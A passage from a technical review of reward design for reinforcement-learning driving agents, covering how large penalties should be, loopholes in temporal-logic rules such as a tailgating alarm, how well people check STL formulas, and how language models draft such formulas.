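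*Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (Yan, Cui and colleagues, 2026) may already provide a suitable setting. It combines safe distances with an ordinary reward machine in CARLA, in scenarios that include merging from a ramp. The agent observes 29 numbers, including the positions and speeds of five vehicles and the ego vehicle's target lane. It does not observe how long it has been too close to another car, so the counter would add a thirtieth number.

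If the agent with the per-second penalty handled cut-ins and merges as well as the one with the counter, designers could do without the duration rule. If the agents with stored history and the LSTM did worse than the one with the counter at first but eventually matched it, the counter's advantage would be that it needs less training. An automaton built from the formula would be worth testing next on rules that a few counters can't represent.

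## How large the penalties should be

An agent that tracks exactly how long it has been too close will still tailgate if doing so earns more reward than keeping its distance. Suppose that staying close earns it $g$ extra points per one-second step, perhaps because it keeps up with fast traffic in the left lane. The designer sets a penalty of $P$ points, which the agent loses at the eleventh consecutive close reading. The count then restarts, so another eleven close readings bring another penalty.

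### A break-even penalty for tailgating

In each round of eleven readings, the agent collects $g$ eleven times and pays $P$ at the last reading. Permanent tailgating is worse than never tailgating if

$$P\,\gamma^{10} > g\,(1 + \gamma + \dots + \gamma^{10}), \qquad\text{or}\qquad P > g\,\frac{1-\gamma^{11}}{(1-\gamma)\,\gamma^{10}}.$$

With a discount factor of 0.99, the eleven rewards are worth 10.47$g$ at the start of the round, and the penalty is discounted to 0.904 of its size. The break-even penalty is therefore 10.47$g$/0.904, or about 11.6$g$.

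Now suppose the simulator makes ten decisions per second. The window still lasts ten seconds, so the penalty comes at the 101st close reading, and the gain from staying close is $g$/10 per step. If the designer leaves the discount factor at 0.99 per step, the 101 gains total 6.38$g$ after discounting, and the penalty shrinks to $0.99^{100}$, or 0.366, of its size. The break-even penalty therefore rises to about 17.4$g$.

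A penalty of 12$g$ deters tailgating at the longer step but not at the shorter one, where each round brings the agent 6.38$g$ in rewards and only 4.39$g$ in penalties after discounting. With the shorter step, a reward or penalty loses half its weight in 7 seconds instead of 69, so the agent gives less weight to later penalties. The designer can correct this by using a discount factor of about 0.999 per step, which gives the same discount per second as the longer step. The break-even penalty is then 10.6$g$, slightly below the longer step's 11.6$g$, because the agent is rewarded for 10.1 seconds of tailgating over 101 short steps, compared with 11 seconds over eleven long steps.

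Another easy mistake is to shorten the time step but still use eleven readings. The rule then forbids following too closely for one second, the break-even penalty is about 1.2$g$, and a penalty of 12$g$ is ten times as large as it needs to be.

These figures compare tailgating forever with never tailgating, but an agent that observes the count can also stay close for ten readings, open the gap briefly and close up again. If opening the gap takes a single reading, any penalty above $g$ makes the agent do this instead of triggering the alarm. If it takes five readings, the threshold is about 3.7$g$. If another car fills the gap and the agent loses its place for good, the threshold is 10.5$g$. A larger penalty can't stop the agent from avoiding the alarm this way, because the formula never becomes true. The designer would have to change the rule, for example by capping the total time spent close.

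### One charge or many

The designer could also charge once per spell of tailgating, however long it lasts, or at every step after the limit. The break-even amounts for permanent tailgating are very different:

| When the agent pays | One-second steps | Tenth-of-a-second steps |
|---|---|---|
| Once per spell | 110.6$g$ | 27.3$g$ |
| Each time the count fills, then restarts | 11.6$g$ | 17.4$g$ |
| Every step after the limit | 1.1$g$ per step | 0.27$g$ per step |

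Shortening the step lowers the break-even size of a single penalty. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, tailgating forever is worth 100$g$ to the agent at one-second steps but only 10$g$ at steps of a tenth of a second. A penalty applied at every step has to rise, from 1.1$g$ to 2.7$g$ per second.

Unlike a single penalty, a penalty that repeats each time the count restarts gives the agent a new reason to drop back, but only as the next penalty approaches. A penalty at every step gives it a constant reason, and a small one is enough. But if that penalty is only slightly above $g$, overrunning the limit by a few seconds barely reduces the agent's total reward, so a designer who cares about short overruns needs a larger penalty.

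### When crashing or parking pays better

Charges at every step can add up to more than the penalty for a crash. Suppose a crash costs $C$ points and ends the drive. If the agent carries on instead, it faces $N$ more steps, each of which earns $r$ and costs $c$. An immediate crash scores higher if

$$C < (c-r)\,\frac{1-\gamma^N}{1-\gamma}.$$

The small reward machine described earlier has this problem. It subtracts 5 points for every step of the tailgating alarm and 50 for a crash. Eleven more alarm steps add up to a 52-point penalty after discounting, so an agent that expects to remain stuck that close for eleven steps would lose fewer points by crashing. The crash penalty would have to exceed 500 to rule this out for any length of time. The agent can usually avoid the alarm penalty by slowing down, so the inequality matters only when it can't, as in a dense jam with a car close behind.

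A very large crash penalty can instead keep an untrained agent parked, as described earlier. If driving carries a probability $h$ of crashing at each step and parking earns nothing, driving is worthwhile only if $r > c + hC$. Let $w$ be the largest net loss per step that the agent can be stuck with. The crash penalty then has to satisfy

$$\frac{w}{1-\gamma} < C < \frac{r-c}{h}.$$

With $w = 5$ and a net gain of 1 point per step in ordinary driving, $C$ must be above 500, and the agent must crash less than once in 500 steps. Cutting $w$ to 0.5 lowers the minimum for $C$ to 50 and lets the agent crash up to once in 50 steps while it learns. Soft penalties that multiply the reward for progress avoid this minimum.

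In *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained several agents in CARLA and saw both stalled and reckless driving. One comparison agent hardly moved and survived for an average of 9,460 steps, while another drove fast and lasted 93. The paper doesn't attribute either failure to the size of a penalty, and the fast agent used a shield, so these cases can help readers recognize such failures but don't explain what causes them.

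### Speed, distance and lane penalties together

Penalties that work separately can fail together. Suppose the agent earns 1 point per step at 30 m/s and proportionally less at lower speeds. A long line of trucks fills the right lane at 22.5 m/s, so following them at a proper distance earns 0.75. The left lane runs at 30 m/s, but the agent loses 0.2 per step for being there and another 0.1 because heavy traffic makes the gaps too short. That leaves 0.7, so the agent earns more by staying behind the trucks.

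Staying behind the trucks earns 0.75. Passing them earns 0.8 with only the lane penalty and 0.9 with only the distance penalty, so the agent passes in either case. With both penalties, passing earns 0.7 and the agent stays behind, which a designer would miss by testing one penalty at a time.

The designer might respond by doubling the speed reward. Passing then earns 1.7 points and following the trucks earns 1.5, so the agent overtakes again. But if the agent tailgates to go faster, doubling the speed reward also doubles $g$. A tailgating penalty that was 12 times $g$ is then only 6 times $g$, well below the break-even level.

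The weighted sum of machines in the framework of Gómez Ruiz and colleagues can have the same effects. Neither evaluation formula in their highway experiment measured how harsher lane penalties affected following distance. A strict priority order avoids such sums but has the problem of trivial gains described earlier.

Zhang and colleagues tested some of these interactions by removing one rule at a time. Without the rule against crossing lane markings, the collision rate was 0.207, compared with 0.143 and 0.170 for two versions with all the rules. Without the collision rule, it was 0.159, which is between those two figures. The rules may overlap, since a car that stays in its lane hits fewer things. But each figure averages only three training runs, and the rates often varied by about 0.1 between runs, so chance could explain all of these differences.

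### Tuning by hand

Most designers still set penalty sizes by trial and error, as did all eight teams that described their process in the 2021 audit. A recent example is *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (Braoui, Bouali and Farhi, 2026). Its agent drives along a simulated city street with one lane in each direction, two sets of traffic lights and a pedestrian crossing. Once per second, the agent changes its speed by up to 3 m/s.

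After tuning, the reward gives 2 points for stopping correctly at a red light or crossing, and deducts 10 for running one and 50 for a collision. It also deducts 10 points per step for speeding or stopping for no reason. If a collision ended the drive, the agent would lose more points for six seconds of speeding than for a crash. This imbalance probably did no harm because the agent can always escape the speeding penalty by slowing down.

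Tuning didn't solve every problem. Braoui and colleagues first penalised the agent for failing to brake within a fixed distance of a red light, but it stopped too early. When they shortened the distance, the agent learned to get around the penalty and break the rules. They eventually left the penalty alone and placed an imaginary stationary car at the stop line, which turned stopping at a light into ordinary car-following. Changing the size of the penalty would not have helped, because the problem was the event that triggered it.

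Designers who set penalties by trial and error still have to judge the trade-offs, but they usually leave that judgement unstated. It is hard to tell from a penalty of −10 how many red lights the designer would let the car run to save an hour. An indifference point, as described earlier, is one way to make that explicit.

### Taking the numbers from people

For following distance, Braoui and colleagues gave the agent a larger reward for headways that were more common among human drivers. They used a curve fitted to 1,341 car-following episodes in NGSIM, a collection of recorded American traffic. The curve peaks at about 1.3 seconds, and their headway includes the length of the car in front.

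Common headways are not necessarily acceptable ones. If a designer used this reward on a motorway at 108 km/h, with a five-metre car ahead, a gap of 27 metres, below which German fines begin, would earn about 1.8 points per step, while the recommended 54 metres would earn only 1.2. The standard for a good gap comes from the drivers who were recorded. The reward also depends only on the present headway, so at the same headway a driver who has just been cut off gets the same reward as one who is tailgating.

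Even with the data, Braoui and colleagues still picked some numbers by hand. They multiplied the headway reward curve by 3 for an agent meant to drive fast and by 1.5 for one meant to drive comfortably. They tested each agent in 25 drives across five levels of traffic. The fast agent kept an average headway of 3.0 seconds and the comfortable one 6.4 seconds. Both are far above the peak of the curve, so other parts of the reward or the stop-and-go traffic must have strongly influenced the headway. Neither agent collided, but an agent that collides in one of every ten drives on average could also complete 25 drives without a collision. They also had no comparison agent with a different headway reward.

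An earlier method, from *Learning-Based Model Predictive Control under Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Cho and Oh, 2018), learns how strictly to apply each rule in each situation. The paper applies it to a conventional controller, which repeatedly plans a short trajectory and carries out only the first step. Each rule has a required margin, the lowest robustness that a plan may have. The margin can be positive, which requires more than bare compliance, or negative, which permits a violation.

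The margins come from expert driving:

1. At each moment of a demonstration, the method records the lowest robustness of each rule over the next few steps.
2. A Gaussian process, a statistical method that predicts a value along with its uncertainty, learns how this number depends on the surrounding traffic.
3. While driving, the controller uses the predicted margin for its current situation. If the prediction is too uncertain, it falls back on a margin of zero.

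In one scenario, an obstacle blocked the ego vehicle's lane on a two-way road. The learned margin for the centre-line rule was negative when the road was clear and positive when an oncoming car was near, so the controller waited for the car to pass and then went around the obstacle. Cho and Oh also trained an agent to imitate the experts' steering and acceleration directly. This agent usually drove much like the controller, but it hit the obstacle in one run. The controller couldn't relax the obstacle rule because Cho and Oh had set that rule's minimum margin to zero by hand.

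In a later test on recorded traffic from US Highway 101, the controller at one point broke both the speed limit and the rule about slowing down behind another car, probably because a fast car was approaching from behind. Many drivers would do the same, but German courts don't normally accept pressure from behind as an excuse for following too closely. The method shifts most of the judgement from the designer to the experts and whoever selects them, though the designer still sets the permitted range of each margin. The evidence is also thin, with heat maps and example trajectories but no success rates.

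Asking people what they prefer depends less on how they drive. In *A Safe Preference Learning Approach for Personalization with Applications to Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), Karagulle, Aréchiga and colleagues showed eight people 50 pairs of simulated drives in each of two scenarios, a stop sign and a pedestrian crossing. The participants picked the drive they liked better in each pair, and the method fitted weights to their choices.

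The weights multiply the parts of a robustness score. In the earlier example with a gap margin of 3 and a speed margin of 2, speed determines the score. A weight of 0.5 on the gap margin shrinks it to 1.5, so the gap determines the score instead. Because every weight is positive, none can turn a violation into compliance, so a drive that breaks the formula always ranks below one that satisfies it, whatever the participants prefer.

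The best of 1,000 random sets of weights predicted 77 per cent of choices at the stop sign and 91 per cent at the crossing, on pairs held back for testing. Two standard preference-learning methods reached about 76 and 89 per cent. The difference was larger when Karagulle and colleagues paired legal drives with illegal ones, using one participant's data. After training on legal drives alone, the standard methods ranked the legal drive higher in only 40 and 31 per cent of pairs, compared with 100 per cent for the weighted formula. Adding illegal drives to the training data raised the standard methods' figures to 87 and 100 per cent.

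Participants saw only drives that obeyed the rules, so the weights describe preferences among lawful drives. The weights don't show how many seconds of tailgating people would accept to avoid a minute in the wrong lane, which a designer needs to know to set penalties. To learn that, a panel would have to compare different violations. Karagulle and colleagues noted that even 50 pairs could feel overwhelming, and their predictions were worse for people who answered inconsistently. They had also not yet used the weights to control a car. *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic* (2025) later extended the approach to robotics and motor racing, and *Expressive Power of WSTL Formulas for Learning to Rank* (2026) studied which rankings weighted formulas can represent.

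### Setting a limit and letting training find the penalty

A designer may find it easier to say how often a violation is acceptable than how many points it should cost. Let $V$ be the average amount of violation under the current policy and $d$ the limit. The agent maximises its ordinary reward minus $\lambda V$, and training adjusts the multiplier $\lambda$ as it goes:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(V - d)\big).$$

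The number $\eta$ controls how fast $\lambda$ changes. The penalty grows while the agent exceeds the limit and shrinks once the agent is below it.

If $V$ counts tailgating alarms, $\lambda$ takes the place of $P$. For an agent that can't dodge the alarm, training would push $\lambda$ towards 11.6$g$ at one-second steps and 17.4$g$ at tenth-of-a-second steps, without anyone having to calculate it. $\lambda$ would also rise automatically if the designer doubled the speed reward. But the limit $d$ has to be achievable. If $d$ is zero and other drivers sometimes force an alarm, $\lambda$ grows forever and the agent ends up ignoring everything except the alarm.

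*Deep reinforcement learning under signal temporal logic constraints using Lagrangian relaxation* (Ikemoto and Ushio, 2022) used a multiplier with an STL formula. A simulated two-wheeled robot had to keep visiting two regions, each at least once in every 100 readings, while using little energy. At first the robot rarely satisfied the formula, so the multiplier grew large, energy use hardly counted, and learning was slow. Learning was much faster when the robot spent the first 300,000 of its 600,000 steps learning the formula alone. On another task, reaching a region and staying there, the robot came near the limit only with this initial training.

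The limit in the first task was −40, on a scale where each step in violation subtracts 1 point before discounting. With a discount factor of 0.99, the robot reaches this limit after 51 violating steps at the start, but being in violation at all 700 steps from step 300 onwards subtracts less than 5 points. A discounted limit therefore barely constrains the later part of a drive. For a driving rule, the designer would do better to limit the undiscounted number of alarms per hour or per 100 kilometres.

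Gao, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *CRLLK*, applied multipliers to lane keeping with small robot cars in a model town. (Their published update has a minus sign where it needs a plus. Taken literally, the penalty would fall as violations rose.) They compared agents that had learned weights with agents that had a fixed reward, using 100 simulated test drives and two training runs for each:

| | Limit | Steering choices, learned | Steering choices, fixed | Continuous control, learned | Continuous control, fixed |
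|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance from lane centre (cm) | 5 | 6.6 | 9.9 | 3.1 | 10.4 |
| Collisions per drive | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.34 |
| Distance reward | none | 69.0 | 46.6 | 62.4 | 51.3 |

The learned weights did better on every measure. Yet both agents with learned weights exceeded the collision limit, one of them more than eightfold, so training toward such a limit does not guarantee that an agent will meet it. The table also includes only one fixed reward for each type of control, and careful tuning might have found a better one.

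The choice of limit still matters, although Gao and colleagues say that learned weights remove the need to tune for each scenario. When they loosened the lane limit from 5 to 7.5 centimetres, the car strayed further from the centre and travelled a greater distance. The designer still has to trade staying centred against distance travelled, but now does so by setting a limit in centimetres, which other people can understand and dispute.

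The CARLA study by Zhang and colleagues combines multipliers with monitors that check temporal-logic rules. The designer sets the limits and a weight for each rule by hand. With a strict limit of 0.02, agents had a collision rate of 0.143 and completed 8 per cent of their routes. With a looser limit of 0.1, the collision rate was 0.170 and agents completed 24 per cent. Ordinary PPO, which has no limit, had a collision rate of 0.262 and completed 1 per cent.

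The results at the other limits tested don't fit this apparent trade-off. Agents trained with a limit of 0.05, which lies between the two, had a collision rate of 0.273 and completed only 2 per cent of their routes. Either the method is very sensitive to the limit or three training runs are too few to measure the limit's effect. With the looser limit, the multiplier had dropped to roughly zero by the end of training, so it is hard to tell how much the learned penalty contributed.

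All these limits apply to averages. A limit of one tailgating alarm per ten drives allows ten alarms in a single drive if the next 99 have none. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026) describes a remedy: the multiplier depends on the state, so the limit applies to each situation separately. *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025) uses such a multiplier in a driving planner and treats its value as a measure of how safe a state is. It counts the multiplier as infinite above a threshold, which the designer must also choose.

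Yan and colleagues warn that penalties and average limits can still permit violations, particularly early in training or in unfamiliar traffic. They cite a study in which a form of Q-learning with hard constraints outperformed both hand-shaped rewards and multipliers. Hard constraints may be the better choice for rules that the car must never break, because they don't require choosing the right penalty size.

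### What a fair comparison would need

Nobody has compared these methods on the same driving task. A useful experiment would give every agent the same simulator, formulas and counter for close readings. It would also give every method the same number of training runs, including those spent choosing limits or adjusting weights by hand. Otherwise a multiplier would look automatic even if finding a workable limit had taken twenty attempts.

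The researchers should set the acceptable number of alarms per 100 kilometres in advance, then measure alarms, crashes, trip times and how often each agent overtakes slow vehicles. A panel that didn't help choose the weights could watch the drives without knowing which method produced them.

The most informative part would be retraining every agent after shortening the time step from one second to a tenth, doubling the speed reward or adding more traffic. A multiplier should adapt to all three changes, but a hand-set penalty should fail after at least some of them unless the designer recalculates it from the break-even formula. If recalculating works as well as a multiplier, the formula is the simpler tool. Heavier traffic is a harder test for weights learned from demonstrations or preferences, because the agent may have to choose between violations that appeared in neither the experts' driving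 nor the examples shown to the panel.

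## Whether the formulas say what people mean

A penalty of the right size makes an agent obey the formula, but this helps only if the formula forbids what its designer wanted to forbid. Many researchers, including Gómez Ruiz and colleagues, recommend temporal logic partly because people can read it. A readable formula can still be hard to check before training, because the designer has to imagine every drive that satisfies it, including drives that no sensible person would attempt.

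### Tailgating without triggering the alarm

The highway event formula always$_{[0,10]}$ danger becomes true at the eleventh consecutive close reading. An agent that repeatedly stays close for ten readings and then opens the gap for one never triggers it, even though it is too close 91 per cent of the time. More frequent readings make this loophole larger. At ten readings per second, a ten-second window has 101 readings, so the agent can be too close 99 per cent of the time without triggering the formula.

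A real car could drive like this with fairly gentle acceleration and braking. Suppose the car ahead holds a steady speed and the ego vehicle starts 20 metres behind it at the same speed. The ego vehicle speeds up at 1 m/s² for 2.75 seconds, slows down at the same rate for 5.5 seconds, and speeds up again for 2.75 seconds. The gap shrinks to about 12.4 metres and returns to 20 metres after 11 seconds, just in time to reset the count.

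This behaviour is a prediction from the formula. The highway experiment didn't test for it, so its results don't show whether any agent learned it. An agent would also need some way to tell how long it had been close.

However, an optimiser has satisfied a driving formula in a similarly minimal way. In *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) create dangerous scenes for testing self-driving software. Their optimiser changes an existing scene as little as possible to satisfy an STL specification. In one specification, the car ahead brakes so that the car behind must react to avoid hitting it. The optimiser chose the lightest braking that satisfied this specification, and placed it late in the scene. In the median scene, the car behind could avoid the crash by braking at only 0.5 m/s², and only 1 of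 73 valid scenes required 2 m/s² or more. Adding a minimum severity to the formula produced harder scenes. At the strictest setting, the median rose to 2 m/s², but the number of valid scenes fell to 64. A learning agent maximises reward instead of minimising changes, but it too can benefit from doing only what the formula requires.

The tailgating formula can also penalise a driver who never stays close behind any one car for long, because "danger" is true when the ego vehicle is close to any car, and the formula doesn't require it to be the same car throughout. Suppose the ego vehicle follows a slow car closely for four seconds, moves out to pass it, and then does the same with a second car and a third. If there is no clear reading in between, the alarm sounds at the eleventh reading.

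### Three repairs on one drive

This example drive has 80 readings, one per second, and contains both problems. In readings 1 to 33, the ego vehicle tailgates a single car, repeating a pattern of ten close readings and then one clear reading three times. The gap then stays clear through reading 60. In readings 61 to 72, three cars cut in one after another, and the ego vehicle is close to each for four readings. The gap is clear again for the last eight readings.

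The table shows how often the agent would receive a penalty under each rule if every close reading that breaks the rule incurred one. The last column gives the largest share of time an agent could spend too close without a penalty.

| Rule | Penalties for tailgating | Penalties for the cut-ins | Most time close without penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: no eleven close readings in a row | 0 | 2 | 91% |
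| Count resets only after three clear readings in a row | 20 | 2 | 77% |
| At most ten close readings in any twenty | 20 | 2 | 50% |
| Separate count for each lead car | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Separate counts, each reset after three clear readings | 20 | 0 | 100% |

On this drive, the original rule lets the tailgater off and penalises the driver whom three others cut off.

If the count resets only after three clear readings, the rule catches the tailgater at reading 12. This requires a second counter, for clear readings, and the agent should observe both counters. The rule can also be unfair to a driver who reopens the gap for two seconds before another car cuts in, because the old count carries over. A tailgater can still spend ten of every thirteen readings too close without being caught. Lowering that share to half would require ten clear readings in a row before a reset, but then two cut-ins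 nine seconds apart would count as one offence.

STL can express a similar rule compactly as always $\lnot$ always$_{[0,8]}$ eventually$_{[0,2]}$ close. A driver breaks this rule if any eleven consecutive readings don't include three clear ones in a row. But a driver who was close at only three evenly spaced readings out of eleven is then treated the same as one who was close at all eleven. The counter is fairer because it adds up only the close readings.

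A sustained reset also protects against noise. Under the original formula, one faulty reading above the threshold cancels ten seconds of tailgating. Zeng and colleagues had the opposite problem with a formula for visible braking, because single-step jitter in their simulated trajectories triggered it by mistake. They fixed it by requiring the braking to last 0.4 seconds.

The cap on total time is the hardest to evade when the agent is following a single car. But the agent has to remember which of the last nineteen readings were close, and in dense traffic it can exceed the cap through no fault of its own. The total also stays over the cap after the gap reopens. In the example, it is still over at reading 80, eight seconds after the last close reading. The designer therefore has to apply the penalty only at close readings, or it will continue after the agent has corrected the gap.

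Counting close readings separately for each car avoids penalizing the cut-ins, but it also lets an agent escape a penalty by tailgating one car for ten seconds, changing lanes, tailgating another for ten seconds and then returning to the first. An additional cap across all cars, such as twenty close readings in any thirty, would limit this tailgating to two thirds of the time without changing the penalties for the example drive.

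The monitor also has to track each car from one reading to the next. The highway agent observes the four closest cars in front, so a position in that list can refer to different cars over time. If the list is sorted by distance, a car that cuts in takes first place and moves the car that was first into second. Splitting the formula into one "always" per place would then treat several cars as one.

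None of these repairs accounts for which car closed the gap. The safe-distance rule R_G1 does, by giving the ego vehicle three seconds to restore the gap after another car cuts in. This exception would be worth keeping alongside a cap.

### How well people check formulas

The loophole is easy to see once someone points it out. In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (2023), Siu, Leahy and Mann tested whether people can find such problems without help. They first looked at 25 papers that claimed people can interpret formal specifications, and found that none had tested this on anyone other than its authors.

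They then recruited 62 adults, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods. The participants learned the rules of a capture-the-flag game on a grid, in which the blue team has to fetch a flag and bring it home while avoiding red players who don't move. They also learned to read STL and answered practice questions with feedback. Each participant then judged 30 specifications for the blue team's plans, drawn at random from 60. There were three possible answers:

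- The specification is valid, because every plan that satisfies it wins the game.
- It is invalid because no plan can satisfy it.
- It is invalid because some plan that satisfies it lets blue lose.

The average score was 45 per cent, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half the specifications were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50 per cent. Participants had a reason to try, since they earned 67 cents for each correct answer and the best scorer could win another $25.

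Some specifications appeared as raw formulas, others as indented English text or decision trees. Neither the format nor the length or nesting of the specification made a significant difference. People familiar with formal methods did somewhat better, but the correlation was weak (0.28). Participants were about equally confident whether they were right or wrong.

People did much better on valid specifications than on invalid ones. When a specification allowed blue to lose, they were wrong more often than right. This is the most worrying result for reward design, because a designer checking a tailgating formula is looking for the same kind of error, a bad drive that the formula allows.

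The study's task differed from reading one driving rule, and a designer who has worked on a formula for weeks might do better. But driving formulas are not always simpler than those in the study. The full formula for "too close for too long" contains eight comparisons, four "and"s and three "or"s.

Halder and colleagues acknowledge that user studies have cast doubt on how interpretable STL is. They reply that in engineering practice, experts write the formulas or software derives them from data. This partly answers the objection, since passengers don't need to read STL. But experts make mistakes, and someone still has to check formulas derived from data.

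Lawyers can help with part of the check. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) describes a project that translates traffic law into structured English and then into logic, and stresses the value of having legal experts confirm that the rules capture the law's intent. But a lawyer who approves the sentence "do not follow too closely for ten seconds" has not checked how the formula's result changes if a single measurement during those ten seconds shows that the car is not too close.

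### Slips in published formulas

Papers by specialists contain mistakes that a reader could easily miss. For example, the highway paper describes "not fast for 10 steps" as "safe for 10 steps", but a car crawling along a motorway would satisfy the formula. A designer who relied on the description might reward an event that the researchers wanted to discourage.

Two other descriptions in the same table are misleading. The formula eventually$_{[0,85]}$ always$_{[0,15]}$ fast is described as "always accelerates eventually", but a car that holds a constant high speed also satisfies it. The matching lane formula is described as "always in right lane eventually", which suggests that the car moves to the right lane and stays there, but the formula allows it to leave after 16 readings.

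In the full task of the August 2026 paper by Bozkurt and colleagues, a position $x$ has to return to the central region, between −2 and 2, after each visit to a target. But the printed conditions for being in that region, $x - 2 \ge 0$ and $-(x+2) \ge 0$, require $x$ to be at least 2 and at most −2, which is impossible. The correct conditions are $2 - x \ge 0$ and $x + 2 \ge 0$. The printed pattern is correct for the targets and the unsafe regions, which lie outside a pair of limits, so it may have been copied.

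The code probably used the right conditions. Under the conditions printed in the paper, no run could visit a target and then return to the centre, yet the trained agents satisfied the full task almost every time. The paper also gives a maximum robustness score of 1.5, which is correct for a central region between −2 and 2, but the maximum under the printed conditions would be 0.

The paper also prints "max" instead of "min" in its definition of robustness for "and". Under that definition, a car that is 5 metres too close but 2 m/s under the speed limit would score +2 on "safe gap and legal speed", as if it had complied with both. A reader who reimplemented the method from the printed definitions could reward tailgating.

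Software can catch some of these errors. *A Tree-Shaped Tableau for Checking the Satisfiability of Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) presents an automatic test of whether any signal can satisfy a formula. Such a test should reject the full task as printed, because the task requires visits to both targets. It would accept the rule about returning to the centre if that rule were checked alone, since a run that never visits a target satisfies it trivially. It would also accept "too close for too long", because that formula is consistent despite its loophole.

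### Formulas drafted by language models

Manas, Zwicklbauer and Paschke (2024), in *TR2MTL*, used a language model to translate traffic rules into metric temporal logic. The prompt lists the permitted operators and gives two worked examples that show how to break a rule into parts, translate each part and combine the results. The researchers tested the system on rules from the German traffic regulations and the Vienna Convention and report high accuracy. They intend it to assist a person, who chooses or edits the translation.

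Even one of the worked examples in the prompt is doubtful. Its rule is that a driver who wants to overtake should signal for $t$ seconds beforehand. But under the operator's definition in the paper's text, the formula only requires the turn signal to have been on at some moment in the last $t$ seconds, so a single blink would be enough. A model that learns from this example could well make the same mistake with "keep a safe distance for three seconds".

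The translation also leaves much to be defined. In the other example, the duty to obey a lane's speed limit becomes a predicate called "keep_lane_speed_limit". This is a sensible first step, but someone still has to define the predicate in terms of measured speeds. For following distance, choosing the reaction time and braking rates is harder than choosing between "always" and "eventually".

In *RESTL*, Fang, Jin and colleagues (2025) give more precise figures for translation into STL, although not for traffic law. They trained a small language model with rewards for using the right conditions, preserving the meaning, keeping the formula short and matching a reference formula. On two general datasets, it scored 68.4 and 59.9 per cent on a measure that compares each formula, symbol by symbol, with the reference. A version of GPT-4 from early 2024 scored 47.3 and 22.6 per cent. These scores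 don't show what share of the formulas was correct, because a correct formula can be written differently from the reference and a formula with one wrong operator can match it almost everywhere. Current models are also much stronger.

In a sample of 100 formulas, the trained model made 15 errors with operators and 18 with numerical values. An earlier version of the model translated "remains less than 0.3" with "eventually" instead of "always". In a following-distance rule, that error would let the ego vehicle comply by reaching the required distance just once.

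In November 2026, Zeng and colleagues published results for six newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. The models drafted STL specifications from short descriptions of common types of crash, and the optimiser then tried to create a matching scene. This produced valid scenes in 152 of 698 attempts, or 22 per cent. When the same models wrote ordinary program code for the optimiser instead, 100 of 698 attempts succeeded.

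An attempt can fail even when the specification is right, because the scene may be unsuitable, so the 22 per cent does not measure translation accuracy. Still, many drafts seem to have required the wrong thing. In 408 of the 543 failed attempts that reached the optimiser, the optimiser could not satisfy a condition about staying on the road. Typically, the draft confined a crossing or turning car to the road the other car was driving on. Such a formula is grammatical and looks harmless, but it rules out the manoeuvre it is meant to describe.

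An automatic checker rejected 111 of the 698 first drafts for problems such as unknown predicates, impossible speeds and attack conditions that the original scene already met. When the researchers ran the rejected drafts unchanged, 3 attempts succeeded. After the models corrected the drafts using the checker's messages, 15 did. However, the checker can't detect when a well-formed rule differs from what the user wanted.

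Manas and colleagues rely on human review to catch errors in the drafts, but participants in the capture-the-flag study tended to approve invalid specifications. Reviewers may well do the same with a plausible draft from a language model, so the review should include test drives as well as the text of the formula.

### What evaluation formulas can catch

Using a separate formula to evaluate whole drives can expose a loophole in the formula that triggers penalties. The two evaluation formulas in the highway experiment could not have exposed this particular loophole because they cover only speed and lane use, so an agent that followed too closely 91 per cent of the time could have passed both.

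A designer could add a similar formula for distance, eventually$_{[0,85]}$ always$_{[0,15]}$ $\lnot$ danger, which requires 16 consecutive readings without danger at some point in the drive. An agent that opens the gap for only one reading in eleven would fail. But an agent that drove this way for 85 readings and then kept its distance for the last 16 would pass, despite being too close for 77 per cent of the drive. The share of time spent too close is a simpler measure and would show that both agents follow too closely, although STL has no operator for it.

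An evaluation formula also has any mistakes in the predicates it shares with the event formula. If "danger" wrongly includes cars in the lanes to the left, both formulas will classify safe driving as tailgating. It is therefore better for someone else to write the evaluation from the original rule, with separate code.

Zeng and colleagues wrote the specifications for their main experiment themselves, and checked the scenes with independent tests that shared no code with the formulas. Of the 204 scenes that the formulas accepted, 203 passed the tests. But the formulas also rejected 81 of the 284 scenes that passed. A designer who checked only the accepted scenes would have missed these errors, which in a reward would mean penalising an agent for acceptable driving.

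Evaluation formulas can lose their independence over time, even though the agent is never rewarded for satisfying them. A designer who trains fifty agents and keeps the one with the best evaluation score is selecting for whatever the formula happens to score highly. The designer should hold back some tests until after choosing the final agent.

Designers could also search for loopholes before training. They could use an optimiser to find the drive that spends the most time too close without triggering the alarm, and the most careful drive that does trigger it. For "too close for too long", the first search should find the pattern of ten close readings and one clear reading. The designer could then watch both drives and decide whether each should have triggered the alarm, which is probably easier than finding the same problems by reading the formula.
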